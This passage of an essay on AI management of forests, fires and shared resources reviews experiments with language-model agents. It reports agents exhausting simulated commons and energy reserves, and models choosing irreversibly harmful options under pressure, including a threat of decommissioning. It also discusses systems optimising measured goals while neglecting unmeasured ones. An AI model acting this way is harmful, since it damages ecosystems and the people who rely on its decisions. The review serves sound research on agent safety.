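Experiments with language models suggest that such similarity is a real possibility. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, studied agents that had to act at the same time without communicating. In one task, two copies of a model had to collect eight coloured balls, and an agent could take a ball only if the other had not chosen it. With no randomness in their answers, the copies never finished, because they kept choosing the same ball and changed their choices in the same way after each collision. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help.

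Buying models from different companies may help less than expected, because Yuan and colleagues cite several studies in which different language models gave strikingly similar answers. Different prompts can reduce the problem, however. When they told each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and its assigned role, the success rate across their tasks was 99.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that tried to predict one another. Although these tasks show that copies tend to act alike, they tested coordination rather than ecological judgement, so they do not measure how often copies would misjudge a forest in the same way.

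Sharing a model also has the advantage that when one agency discovers a fault, the developer can correct it for everyone, whereas the lesson of an exhausted spruce plantation took generations to spread. This helps most when faults show up quickly and in one place first, and least with slow variables, because by the time the first forest fails, the others may have spent decades under the same policy. Agencies could protect themselves by deliberately managing some areas differently, which would also give them a comparison to learn from.

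### What the system does not measure

Foresters in Prussia counted wood and overlooked the soil. *Algorithmic conservation in a changing climate* (Scoville, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) raised a similar concern that machine learning in conservation can neglect whatever its data leave out. An AI manager can make such an omission more harmful by pursuing the measured goal more thoroughly than a person would.

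In fire management, the easiest things to measure are how quickly fires are detected, how many are stopped and how much land burns. A system could improve on all three while the forest became more dangerous. The data would not include the mild fires that would have thinned stands of young trees, because those fires never happened. The data may also leave out local uses of fire, such as burning by Indigenous people to encourage particular plants. Jason Fallon of the U.S. Wildland Fire Service told Falconer that, in an evacuation, a model may lack the information that the people at the end of a road have no cars.

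More capable AI could also reduce this blindness. Baydemir describes sensors that record many wavelengths of light to assess the condition of fuel before a fire starts. Laser scanning can show how many small trees have grown beneath the large ones. If agencies paid as much attention to these measurements as to the area burned, they could watch the slow variable that most affects the next fire. But the measurements have to influence the manager's goal. A system that measures fuel but is rewarded only for stopping fires has no incentive to reduce the fuel, unless it plans far enough ahead to account for more fires escaping control as fuel builds up.

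Some things are hard to measure no matter how good the sensors are. The value of a rare species may become clear only in a future drought. Local people often notice changes that no sensor was designed to detect, so an agency that replaces their reports with automatic monitoring may miss those changes even though it collects more data.

### How language-model agents treat renewable resources

A language model can manage a simulated resource without special training. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river for 12 months. In the lake, the fish left after each month's catch double, up to a limit of 100 tons, and the stock collapses if it falls below 5 tons. GPT-4o, the best model of the time, kept the resource going in only 53 per cent of runs, and most models never did. The agents did better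 when they could talk to each other, and when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Prompts still make a large difference. With Yuan and colleagues' method, the agents' total gain in GovSim was 400, compared with 207 when they tried to predict one another. A poor result can therefore reflect the agents' setup as well as the model's ability.

*Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues, 2025) tested how groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents handled shocks to a shared resource. Each group picked apples from six trees, which regrew fruit only while some was left. A greedy program also picked apples throughout, and the researchers removed apples at random one to three times per game. People preserved more trees and apples than the agents did, whether or not the people could talk to each other.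 The agents did much worse as the shocks became more severe, though communication helped them. GPT-4 was already an old model by 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that more recent models failed in a different setting. Four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model shared a reserve of renewable energy. Each had to protect its own electricity supply, and they could not communicate. All three models preserved the reserve when their combined demand did not exceed its maximum replacement rate. When demand was 20 per cent above that rate, their early requests averaged 21 per cent above it, and the reserve fell below its most productive level within five to seven rounds.

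The agents could have prevented this by cutting their demand. A planner who valued the next round's service at 95 per cent of this round's would have kept the reserve going, and so would four selfish users with the same patience. The models behaved as if they cared much less about the future, although the study did not establish how they reasoned. Two of the three models were small, inexpensive versions, and agents that could negotiate might have done better. The agents not only used up the stock but also damaged a slow variable, the reserve's capacity, which fell after deep discharge and recovered slowly.

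In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (October 2026) gave models operational decisions in which at least one option would cause irreversible harm for a short-term gain and another would benefit everyone. They repeated the decisions at six levels of pressure. The lowest was neutral, and higher levels included a performance target, an instruction to treat one measure as the only goal, a threat to decommission the model, and an instruction to ignore side effects.

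Qwen3-30B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, never chose the irreversible option at the two lowest levels of pressure. As pressure increased further, the rate rose to 9, 14, 64 and 77 per cent. The researchers further trained three copies on documents about decisions that benefit people, nature and AI together. At the highest pressure, these copies chose the irreversible option in 5, 18 and 32 per cent of cases. Surprisingly, the copy with the lightest training had the lowest rate. That ordering is uncertain because each rate comes from one run of 22 scenarios, and because changing only the software that ran the original model shifted its score by almost as much as the trained copies differed from each other. The gap between the original model and the trained copies is much larger.

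Northen and Wang also tested 21 widely available models. Two never chose the irreversible option, while one chose it in about 93 per cent of cases, averaged over the levels of pressure. The researchers concluded that most of the models expressed concern for living systems but gave way under pressure. Claude models helped create the scenarios, and the researchers acknowledged that this might have favoured Claude models, which were among those that best resisted the pressure.

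The pressures in this test resemble those on the agencies in premise 4. But Northen and Wang kept their scenarios private, so it is hard to judge how closely the scenarios match the decisions a forester or dam operator faces.

Most of these experiments test whether agents take too much from a shared stock, not whether they suppress variation. GovSim gives its highest efficiency score to agents that take exactly 50 tons of fish every month, and nothing in the simulation makes a steady catch dangerous. An agent could therefore do well in GovSim and still manage a real forest the way Holling and Meffe warned against. To test for the pathology, researchers could simulate a forest in which putting out every fire is rewarded for many rounds while fuel builds up, and see whether more capable models let the mild fires burn or just delay the collapse for longer.
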